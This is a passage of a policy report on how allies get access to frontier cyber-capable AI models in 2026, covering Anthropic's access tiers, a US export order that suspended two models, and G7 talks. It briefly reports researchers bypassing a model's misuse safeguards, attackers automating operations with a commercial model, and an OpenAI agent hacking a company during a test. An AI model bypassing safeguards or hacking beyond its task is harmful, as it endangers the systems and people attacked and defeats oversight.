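The European Commission has since sought a more regular way to get access than negotiating separately for each model. In July 2026 it published its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, which aims to create "structured mechanisms" for secure access to advanced systems, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. The plan cannot by itself oblige the US government to allow a model's export.

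### Arming defenders before attackers

These programmes follow what the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls "differential access", the idea that defenders should get powerful AI capabilities earlier, or in a stronger form, than potential attackers. The argument depends on timing. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards. If so, defenders had until some point between December 2026 and June 2027 to fix the flaws such models could find. A general release in April would have given attackers access to Mythos at the same time as defenders, and an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw.

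Some evidence suggests that members used the time. *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk, reports that some Glasswing participants counted at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. At the American contractor Booz Allen, one analyst reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that had previously taken a larger team months. But the participants reported these numbers themselves, and Anthropic did not publish how severe the flaws were or how many had been fixed. Finding flaws is also the easier part of the job, and Anthropic says the delay now lies in verifying, disclosing and patching them.

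An access list also does nothing about attackers who already have good enough tools. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that in late 2025 automated most of an operation against about 30 targets, using a commercially available model and some custom software. This weakens the claim that restricting the best model prevents attacks, and adds to the case for getting that model to defenders quickly, including those in allied countries. Anthropic accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but by June it had given access to about 200 organisations.

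A company can reach more defenders by sharing its model's results without sharing the model. In August, Anthropic announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs but cannot give the model other instructions. Anthropic planned to let security companies build the model into their own products in the same way. A company in an allied state could benefit from Mythos without a place on the access list, though it would still depend on a hosted service.

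### Criteria, appeals and terms

RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for releasing the most capable models in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. But it complains about accountability, asking who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse an excluded applicant has.

OpenAI had addressed part of this in April, when it promised "clear, objective criteria" and said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". But under its terms for Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI may suspend or end a member's access at its sole discretion and without a refund. Members may not share their access with outsiders, and most must cover OpenAI's costs if their misuse leads to a third-party claim.

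Anthropic published much more about its conditions in October, when it moved Glasswing members into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. By early December the tiers included Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest Mythos model.

| Tier | Work allowed | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, analysis of malicious software, checking of flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
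| Red Team Access | Authorised trial attacks, development of exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised trial attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

The December version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the evidence applicants need, including which professional certificates count. This meets much of RUSI's demand for published criteria, but does less to provide recourse. Rejected applicants can reapply to Anthropic after seven days, but the page describes no appeal to anyone else. In April, Anthropic had suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do such work.

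The conditions that matter most to allies are the least precise. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) listed several reasons why Anthropic might refuse an organisation, including the legal environment in which it operates and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It did not say which countries' laws concerned it, and several of the reasons could apply to an allied defence contractor at once. The December version omits the reasons, so it is unclear whether Anthropic still applies them.

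Terms also differ by firm. A European company that wants both Mythos and GPT-5.6-Cyber has to satisfy two sets of rules and can lose access to either model separately. RUSI worries more about the effect on developers. Without a common standard, each developer negotiates with Washington alone, and one in a dispute with the government is badly placed to refuse its requests. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related complaint in June, after the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of government-approved American organisations. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote, according to ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026), a Reuters report.

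By December, Anthropic was reviewing every application for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government. A German grid operator that wanted to test its control systems with this level of access would need to satisfy both Anthropic and US officials. Anthropic does not mention any role for the German government in the review. US agencies also gained their own route to access. On 1 December, unwire.hk reported that Anthropic had made Mythos 5.2 available to vetted public-sector security teams on Amazon's cloud for the US government.

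## The American order of June 2026 that suspended foreign access to two models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a government licence before letting any foreigner, anywhere in the world, use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all its customers within hours. The controls lasted 18 days, during which even foreign organisations that had passed Anthropic's checks for Mythos 5 could not use it.

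### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model before the developer shared it with other partners, and the signed version reduced this to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm.

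Under Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. Agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the scheme, which is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools. He did not mention allies or specify whether a trusted partner could be foreign.

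Developers can choose whether to take part. Trump added that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorised a mandatory licence for releasing a new model, but ten days later his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed a licence requirement on two models. This is consistent with the order's text, because the limit applies only to that section and a later clause preserves every agency's existing legal powers. Lutnick used one of those powers, export control.

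### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong protections against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer protections and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around some of Fable 5's protections, which let them use it to identify software flaws. Gizmodo reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told federal officials about the research, and that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply once Lutnick's letter arrived.

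Lutnick required an individual licence for each transfer of either model to a foreign person. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, this covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. The requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter. Lutnick also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

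The order did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. Britain got no exemption, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. The letter told Anthropic to submit licence applications through a Commerce Department website, and under this procedure foreign users could not apply in their own names. A Danish ministry that wanted Fable 5 back would have had to persuade Anthropic to apply and then wait for American officials to decide.

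### Why Americans and cloud customers lost service too

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals in the United States, including those working for American businesses. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that, to be sure of complying, it had to disable both models for everyone, including Americans. Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the result as a de facto ban in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*.

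The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out that this could keep the model from some of the researchers best able to fix its safeguards.

Customers who reached the models through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud also lost access. Lutnick had applied the licence requirement to the models themselves, so it covered a company in Madrid that bought Fable 5 through Microsoft. Service resumed on Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July, and the company promised to restore it on the three clouds "as quickly as possible". Buyers who had signed with several cloud companies to avoid relying on one still lost access if they used the same suspended model through all of them.

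### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, and Anthropic complained that the letter lacked specifics. These accounts are consistent if Lutnick named the legal category of risk without giving evidence for it.

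David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly gave a fuller account. According to Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the weakness, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Anthropic refused. Sacks argued that the weakness could help someone make a cyber weapon work and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

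Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only a few minor flaws, all previously known. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. It argued that withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as it used a fair and transparent process set out in law.

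Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on the day the controls ended, describes further tests. Amazon's report had included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Every other model Anthropic tried could reproduce it, including several of its own older and less capable ones. Anthropic was testing its own product with a great deal of money at stake, but outsiders could repeat the comparison on the other companies' models. Many specialists shared Anthropic's view. PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reports that more than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter asking for an end to the controls.

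Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said in response to reports about Jassy (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had made its own assessment, and cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that evaluates AI models. But according to Anthropic, CAISI later tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own testers undercut the case for taking Fable 5 off the market.

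The government had a better argument for restricting Mythos 5 than for restricting Fable, because Mythos 5 did not have Fable's safeguards. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports American concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. That concern would have been a reason to review who received Mythos, but it does not explain why ordinary foreign users, such as a shopkeeper in Norway, had to stop using Fable.

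Politics may also have played a part. The government had tried earlier in the year to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the new controls by recalling that the Pentagon had already thrown the company out. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. Whatever the motive, the order showed that allied users can lose a service because of a dispute between its supplier and the American government.

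### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Anthropic negotiated relief from the order. According to Fortune (2026), its co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei took a hands-off role that helped reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick sent Brown a letter ending the Mythos 5 licence requirement for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list had more than 100 organisations, all American, including large companies and government agencies.

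A French engineer at an American bank on the list could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but an engineer at a French bank in Paris could not. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He kept the controls on Fable 5 in place, so for four days approved organisations could use the riskier model while the one built for the public remained unavailable.

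On 30 June Lutnick wrote again to say that a licence was "no longer required" to export either model, as quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). In return, according to DW, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed. The law firm Spencer Fane calls this "a conditional reprieve" and notes that the specific terms of the commitments remain undisclosed.

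Anthropic published an outline promising designated government agencies expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, significant computing power for government research, and prompt notice of serious weaknesses. It had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The filter led to more refusals of harmless programming requests, which Fable 5 now passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

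Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Fortune reports that Lutnick described the previous two weeks as work to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. He did not mention in that description the interests of the countries whose access he had suspended.

Accounts differ on whether Mythos 5 also returned. S&P Global wrote in mid-July that Commerce had only "partially reversed" the restriction, while Baran described a complete withdrawal. Lutnick's letter ended the licence requirement for both models, which supports Baran's account of the law. But Anthropic wrote on the same day that it had restored Mythos 5 only for the American organisations approved on 26 June, and that it was still working with the government to expand access to other Glasswing partners at home and abroad. A one-line update on 1 July announced that access to both models was "now restored" but did not specify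 for whom.

After 30 June, foreign organisations no longer needed an American licence to use Mythos 5, but they still needed Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic was consulting the American government before giving it. ENISA, for example, waited until September for access.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | Selected Glasswing partners |
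| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved American organisations |
| 30 June | No customers, but no licence needed | The same American organisations, but no licence needed for others |
| 1 July | The public, on Anthropic's own platforms first | American organisations; foreign partners depended on further talks |

### The legal basis, and why lawyers disputed it

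Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department normally writes a general rule naming the controlled items, as it did for chips. It can act faster with an "is-informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular item and takes effect at once. Rozenshtein notes that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

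The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary licence applications, but Kessler told the House committee that an is-informed letter did not need their approval and that they had not reviewed this one. A foreign government hoping that American diplomats would speak up for it therefore could not count on their being consulted before a letter went out.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies the powers that Lutnick cited. One section of the 2018 act allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security. A section of the export regulations lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military intelligence service in a country of concern. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials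 factual grounds to fear this. But the provision is tied to named countries such as China and Russia, and the firm could find no precedent for using it to require a licence for all foreigners worldwide.

The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, if a company in Texas shows controlled technical plans to an Indian engineer in its own office, the law treats this as an export to India. The rule exempts American citizens and permanent residents but covers people on temporary work visas, which many engineers at American AI companies hold.

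To apply the rule to a hosted model, the government has to show that a user receives something controlled. The weights are the easiest part of a model to fit into export law, as the Diffusion Rule showed, but customers with hosted access never receive them. A control on weights would therefore affect Anthropic's foreign engineers but hardly any of its customers.

Rozenshtein considers whether the government could instead control what a model writes. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Working instructions for a controlled hacking tool might qualify, but an answer to a Belgian accountant's tax question would not. To ban all foreign use on this basis, officials would have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop the dangerous answers, a point on which they and the company disagreed.

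Lutnick went further and treated access to the running model as the controlled export. But in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS had found that letting a foreigner use software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring foreign remote access under export control. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought the Commerce Department lacked this power. It also points out that Lutnick never identified which controlled items the models were needed to develop, produce or use.

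Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for the government. Export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. If officials believed that foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, it was prudent to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. Tech Policy Press describes the underlying reasoning as an analogy between access to an AI capability and a transfer of controlled knowledge.

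The analogy has some force, because a spy who gets a working attack from a hosted model hardly needs the model's weights. But it mainly supports giving the Commerce Department power over hosted access. The department's opinions and the House's bill suggest that it lacked that power in June, and judging by the published arguments, its critics have the stronger legal case.

On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, whether he had tested rival models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. Lutnick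 then withdrew the controls that the company was challenging, so a ruling on whether hosted access counts as an export may have to wait for another case.

### Effects in allied countries

The order probably did little immediate practical damage to most allied users. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, too short for many businesses to have built anything important around it, and they could go back to older models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available. A similar order against a model that hospitals and ministries had used for two years would do far more harm.

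Network defenders with access to Mythos 5 lost more, because by Anthropic's account no other model was as good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios reported that the loss had "stunted" American allies' cyber capabilities, but that can only have been true of organisations that already had the model, and many did not. In late May the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said that British banks were still waiting for Mythos. Anthropic was willing to offer a trial, but there seemed to be a political hold-up, according to Reuters' *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*. For those banks, the order prolonged a delay that had begun weeks earlier.

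Governments complained more about the uncertainty. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". European officials and other allies told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. Foreign users did not know when they would get either model back. An article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank, argues that the government exaggerated the danger and that the episode gave allies good reason to doubt the United States as a partner and American companies as suppliers. Even allies that believed the danger was real had seen that Washington could cut them off without distinguishing them from China.

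### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick approved his list for Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. The company had shown the government the model's capabilities beforehand and, at the government's request, released it only to "a small group of trusted partners". OpenAI said it had told the government who the partners were. Semafor described them as government-approved, which implies that officials had a veto. It is unclear from the published wording how much say officials had over individual partners.

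OpenAI called the restriction a short-term step and hoped to make the model more widely available "in the coming weeks" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. The company also said the reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios. By August it was publishing test results for ordinary customers of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model had become more widely available.

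Lutnick did not need an export licence to bring about this delay. American businesses outside the group also had to wait, so OpenAI's restriction was not based on nationality. It still mattered to allies, because for several days in late June neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's newest model was available to the general public anywhere. A European bank with contracts at both companies could use only their older models, unless it belonged to OpenAI's small group. Since OpenAI held its model back before launch, no customer lost a working service, and the delay attracted less attention than Anthropic's shutdown.

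### An exception or a precedent

Lutnick's worldwide ban on foreign users lasted less than three weeks, and he dropped it once Anthropic had made commitments about its future models. The order has so far been the only one of its kind, but the government kept the power it had claimed, and developers now negotiate knowing that the government might use it again.

Kessler made this explicit in July, when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, given that the June executive order was voluntary. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's procedure. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.6 is consistent with that pressure, although the company may have had other reasons to cooperate. The government has also kept its influence at Anthropic, where US officials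 were helping to vet users of the most sensitive cyber tools in December.

Congress could give the practice a clearer legal basis. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" in July, after an OpenAI agent hacked a technology company during a test. Lieu had signed the June letter questioning Lutnick's legal authority, so he seems to have objected to how the government stopped a model rather than to the government having the power to stop one.

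Mayer Brown suggests a more modest change, in which BIS would publish the technical characteristics that make a model subject to control. Allied governments could then at least see which models they might lose, and plan for the loss. Speaking of new rules in general, Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". If BIS continues to work by letter, outsiders will struggle to tell how often it uses this power, because an is-informed letter is private unless someone discloses it. Anthropic announced its letter within hours, but a developer that receives one before launching a model could postpone the launch without disclosing the letter.

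## The G7 discussion of a "trusted partners" scheme

Three days after the June suspension, the leaders of the G7 (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) met at Évian-les-Bains in France. During the summit, diplomats told reporters about a plan to give "trusted partners" of the United States access to models that other foreigners could not use. The leaders published no such plan, and by autumn G7 ministers were discussing who could use frontier models less than how to test them.

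### What the leaders and companies discussed

The Financial Times first reported on 16 June, citing its sources, that the European Union and the United States were in talks on access to advanced AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU en VS bespreken toegangsregeling tot geavanceerde AI, meldt FT* (2026). *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) gave a broader account the same day, based on what three unnamed diplomats told Reuters. One said that several delegates had discussed the idea on the fringes of the opening dinner on 15 June, mainly with Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary behind the suspension. A limited number of partners would be exempt from the ban on non-Americans. Another diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies.

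These diplomats did not name any country or company that would qualify, and they spoke only of American frontier models from developers like Anthropic. The June ban covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so an exemption would have had to include at least those two models.

It is also unclear whose idea the scheme was. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) describes the French president, Emmanuel Macron, as leading the talks. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026) calls the formula a compromise, neither purely French nor a ready-made American concession. The White House did not confirm the plan. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a longer version of the Reuters story, reports that an official said only that the US president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies"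 and remained committed to addressing the security concerns about Anthropic's model.

Macron told reporters that he had pleaded forcefully with the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). He welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the ban a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared losing it at any moment, and he expected progress on access within weeks, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

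The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined the G7 leaders for lunch on 17 June, along with executives from smaller companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. China came up several times, according to a participant's notes described in Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI told the leaders not to "cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" and called for an international forum to set standards for testing. Such a forum could help an allied government judge a model, but would not give that government a right to use it. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, wanted the G7 to produce the world's second most capable AI as well as the first. That would reduce the allies' dependence on American models, but only after years of investment.

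### What the official texts contain

At the close of the summit, Macron listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously (*Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron*, 2026). They covered subjects such as cancer, Ebola, critical minerals and migrant smuggling, and none was about access to AI models.

The G7 leaders included a paragraph on frontier AI in their statement on economic growth. They asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks and opportunities, asked the group's cyber experts to share more information, and encouraged dialogue between cybersecurity agencies. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) quotes a further commitment to share data and develop common standards for assessing models. None of these measures gave a bank in Milan, for example, a right to access Mythos 5.

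Macron went further in his own remarks, saying the leaders had agreed to build "a platform for discussion and cooperation" among democracies, which would set common standards and share information about cybersecurity. Ministers were to finalise the work in September. He argued that democracies had to keep frontier models away from authoritarian regimes while still cooperating with one another, but he did not promise the platform's members access to the models.

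### What a working scheme would need

The first decision would be whether to approve countries or companies. If the United States approved France as a whole, a French hospital would qualify automatically, and American officials would have to trust the French government to police users. If the United States approved companies, it could check each one, but large firms would probably get in first, as they did with Project Glasswing. The scheme would also have to cover members' foreign employees, as Lutnick's list of 26 June did for American organisations.

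In return, members would have to verify their users, stop them from lending accounts to outsiders, and report misuse. These duties are meant to address Lutnick's fear of diversion to foreign military intelligence. Allied chip buyers were asked for a similar promise under the Diffusion Rule. The duties are easier to enforce than rules on chips because the developer of a hosted model can watch for some misuse itself.

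Under American export law, the Commerce Department would grant and revoke approval. A G7 committee could advise the department but could not overrule it unless the United States changed its law. The department could, on its own, publish a licence exception like the one for 18 allies in the Diffusion Rule. Officials would then have to amend a public rule to end the scheme for everyone. They might still block a particular model by letter, unless the exception ruled this out.

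Notice of a suspension would matter most to organisations that had built services around a model. A hospital, for example, might need months to replace the model in its systems. A workable rule could allow immediate suspension when officials suspect a leak and require 90 days' notice in other cases.

An appeal would have to go to someone other than the official who withdrew the access. The member would also need to see enough of the evidence to answer it, which would be difficult if the evidence came from classified intelligence.

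### A member that loses approval

Suppose Portugal is a trusted partner, and American officials suspect that a contractor at a Portuguese power company has let a Chinese buyer use the company's Mythos 5 account. The table compares a set of bilateral licences with one possible set of club rules.

| | Separate bilateral licences | Club with common rules |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Commerce withdraws Portugal's approval | Commerce suspends the power company and refers the case to a committee of members |
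| Notice to other Portuguese users | Whatever the licence promises, possibly none | 90 days, if the committee decides against Portugal |
| Evidence | Commerce decides what to show Portugal | The committee and Portugal see it in confidence |
| Portugal's remedy | Lobbying in Washington | A hearing, followed by a vote |
| Role of other allies | None, and their own licences continue | They vote, and must carry out the decision |

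With a bilateral licence, Portuguese hospitals could lose Mythos 5 because of one contractor at a power company. Washington could also withdraw approval over an unrelated trade dispute, and France might keep quiet to protect its own licence. In the club, American officials would have to persuade the other members to vote for withdrawing access. Washington could still ignore the vote because it has jurisdiction over the developer, but every member would then know that its own guarantee was worth little.

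Bilateral licences have advantages too. If the leak is real, Commerce can stop it without waiting for governments that might want to protect a friend. The United States can also offer a close ally such as Britain more than it would give every member of a club. And a club could punish Portugal more severely. Under separate American licences, Portugal could still buy from Mistral, but a club's common rules might require France to stop Mistral from supplying it as well.

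### Whether Washington preferred separate deals

Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) gives the clearest support for the view that it did. The London think tank writes that the Trump administration rejects inclusive, multilateral decisions on AI and "prefers bilateral partnerships", often with AI developers involved. It cites data-centre projects in the United Arab Emirates and Norway. This is an analyst's judgement about American AI policy in general, not an official statement about access to models.

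Henna Virkkunen, the European Commissioner for technology, said in September that the US government had publicly rejected international regulation because it feared harm to innovation (mitk.am, *ԵՄ-ն Թրամփին. Մենք կշարունակենք պնդել գլոբալ արհեստական ինտելեկտի անվտանգության կանոնների վրա*, 2026). In the autumn, an anonymous White House official called a French proposal for a G7 testing group vague and said the administration worried about unnecessary bureaucracy (UA.News, *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative*, 2026).

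Both objections would be stronger against a club whose members could vote against the Commerce Department. They are consistent with Chatham House's reading, but they do not show that Washington had ruled out approving several allies on the same terms.

### What the partners wanted

France wanted access to frontier AI systems. Macron asked for security agencies to cooperate first, so that governments would work together smoothly on cybersecurity. He also promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation failed.

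Germany's public statements dealt less with access. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said at the time of the summit that Europe needed to catch up on technology (Sunniva Rose, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, The National, UAE, 2026). The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, later called for an international AI safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (Calea Europeană, *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*). Such a body would inspect developers, but Germany would still need a separate agreement to secure access.

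The European Commission objected to the suspension in almost the same words it had used against the Diffusion Rule. Virkkunen said Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner, according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She also called for quick measures to reduce the EU's dependence on foreign technology. At the lunch, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that both sides would benefit if Europeans could safely use the best models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU chief says Europe, US need to be 'strong partners in AI'*.

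The Commission pursued this through a planned technology dialogue with Washington. Axios reported in early July that an EU delegation was in the United States to settle the dialogue's scope, how often the two sides would meet, and at what level. The two sides were expected to discuss frontier models, chip supply chains and cybersecurity. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation."

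Regnier's limit matters because the United States could ask the EU to weaken its rules for American developers in exchange for access. In September the American ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, said he would urge the bloc to work with the United States on AI, but that Washington would not let others regulate American companies so heavily that they could not outpace China. Ekonomist's *AB güvenlik standartlarından taviz vermiyor* reported that Regnier said the same month that the EU would not compromise on its safety standards. Neither side's position had apparently changed much since July.

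Regnier also said that ENISA could already test most of the leading models. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 through the Commission's separate talks with Anthropic, so the EU gained that access without giving up its rules in exchange. But those talks covered testing by one agency and did not give European banks and power companies a general right to use the model.

The United Arab Emirates asked for a say in the controls. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios that trusted partners should help with the process so that countries applied similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed". In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), he described his country's aim as "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners" and said it was too early to tell how orders like the one against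 Anthropic would affect that aim. He also said the United States needed to deploy its technology around the world to keep its economic weight and security. A scheme limited to the G7 would have excluded the Emirates, even though they already had a bilateral agreement on chips.

### From access to testing, July to December

Lutnick lifted the export controls on 30 June, so trusted partners no longer needed an exemption. The G7's later work concentrated on safety. On 22 September Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested a body like the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes recommendations. A board with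 similar powers could advise Washington to keep a model available but could not require it to.

France proposed a high-level group to test advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. Its digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, told the French Senate that she had sought commitments at two ministerial meetings, in September and October. UA.News, citing Politico, reported that the United States would not agree to a joint text with the other six countries and asked them to wait for its own assessment.

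Jiji Press's *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* gives a more positive account of the online meeting on October 20. Ministers agreed to strengthen cooperation and consider common methods of assessing risk. The two accounts are compatible because France published only its own summary as chair, which mentioned the high-level group as something to consider. Le Hénanff intended to resume the talks in December, the last month of the French presidency.

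In October, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership on AI security, with plans to develop compatible standards, share sensitive information and possibly exchange staff, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). They made no promise about access to models, and neither could have guaranteed the other access to an American one. Britain also promised to make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027.

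## Pre-release testing by the UK AI Security Institute, lost and restored

Britain has had better early access to American models than most allies, though only for testing. Since 2024 its AI Security Institute (AISI) has examined many leading models before release. In September 2026 the press reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Britain's lobbying restored its access within three weeks of that report.

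### What the institute does with early access

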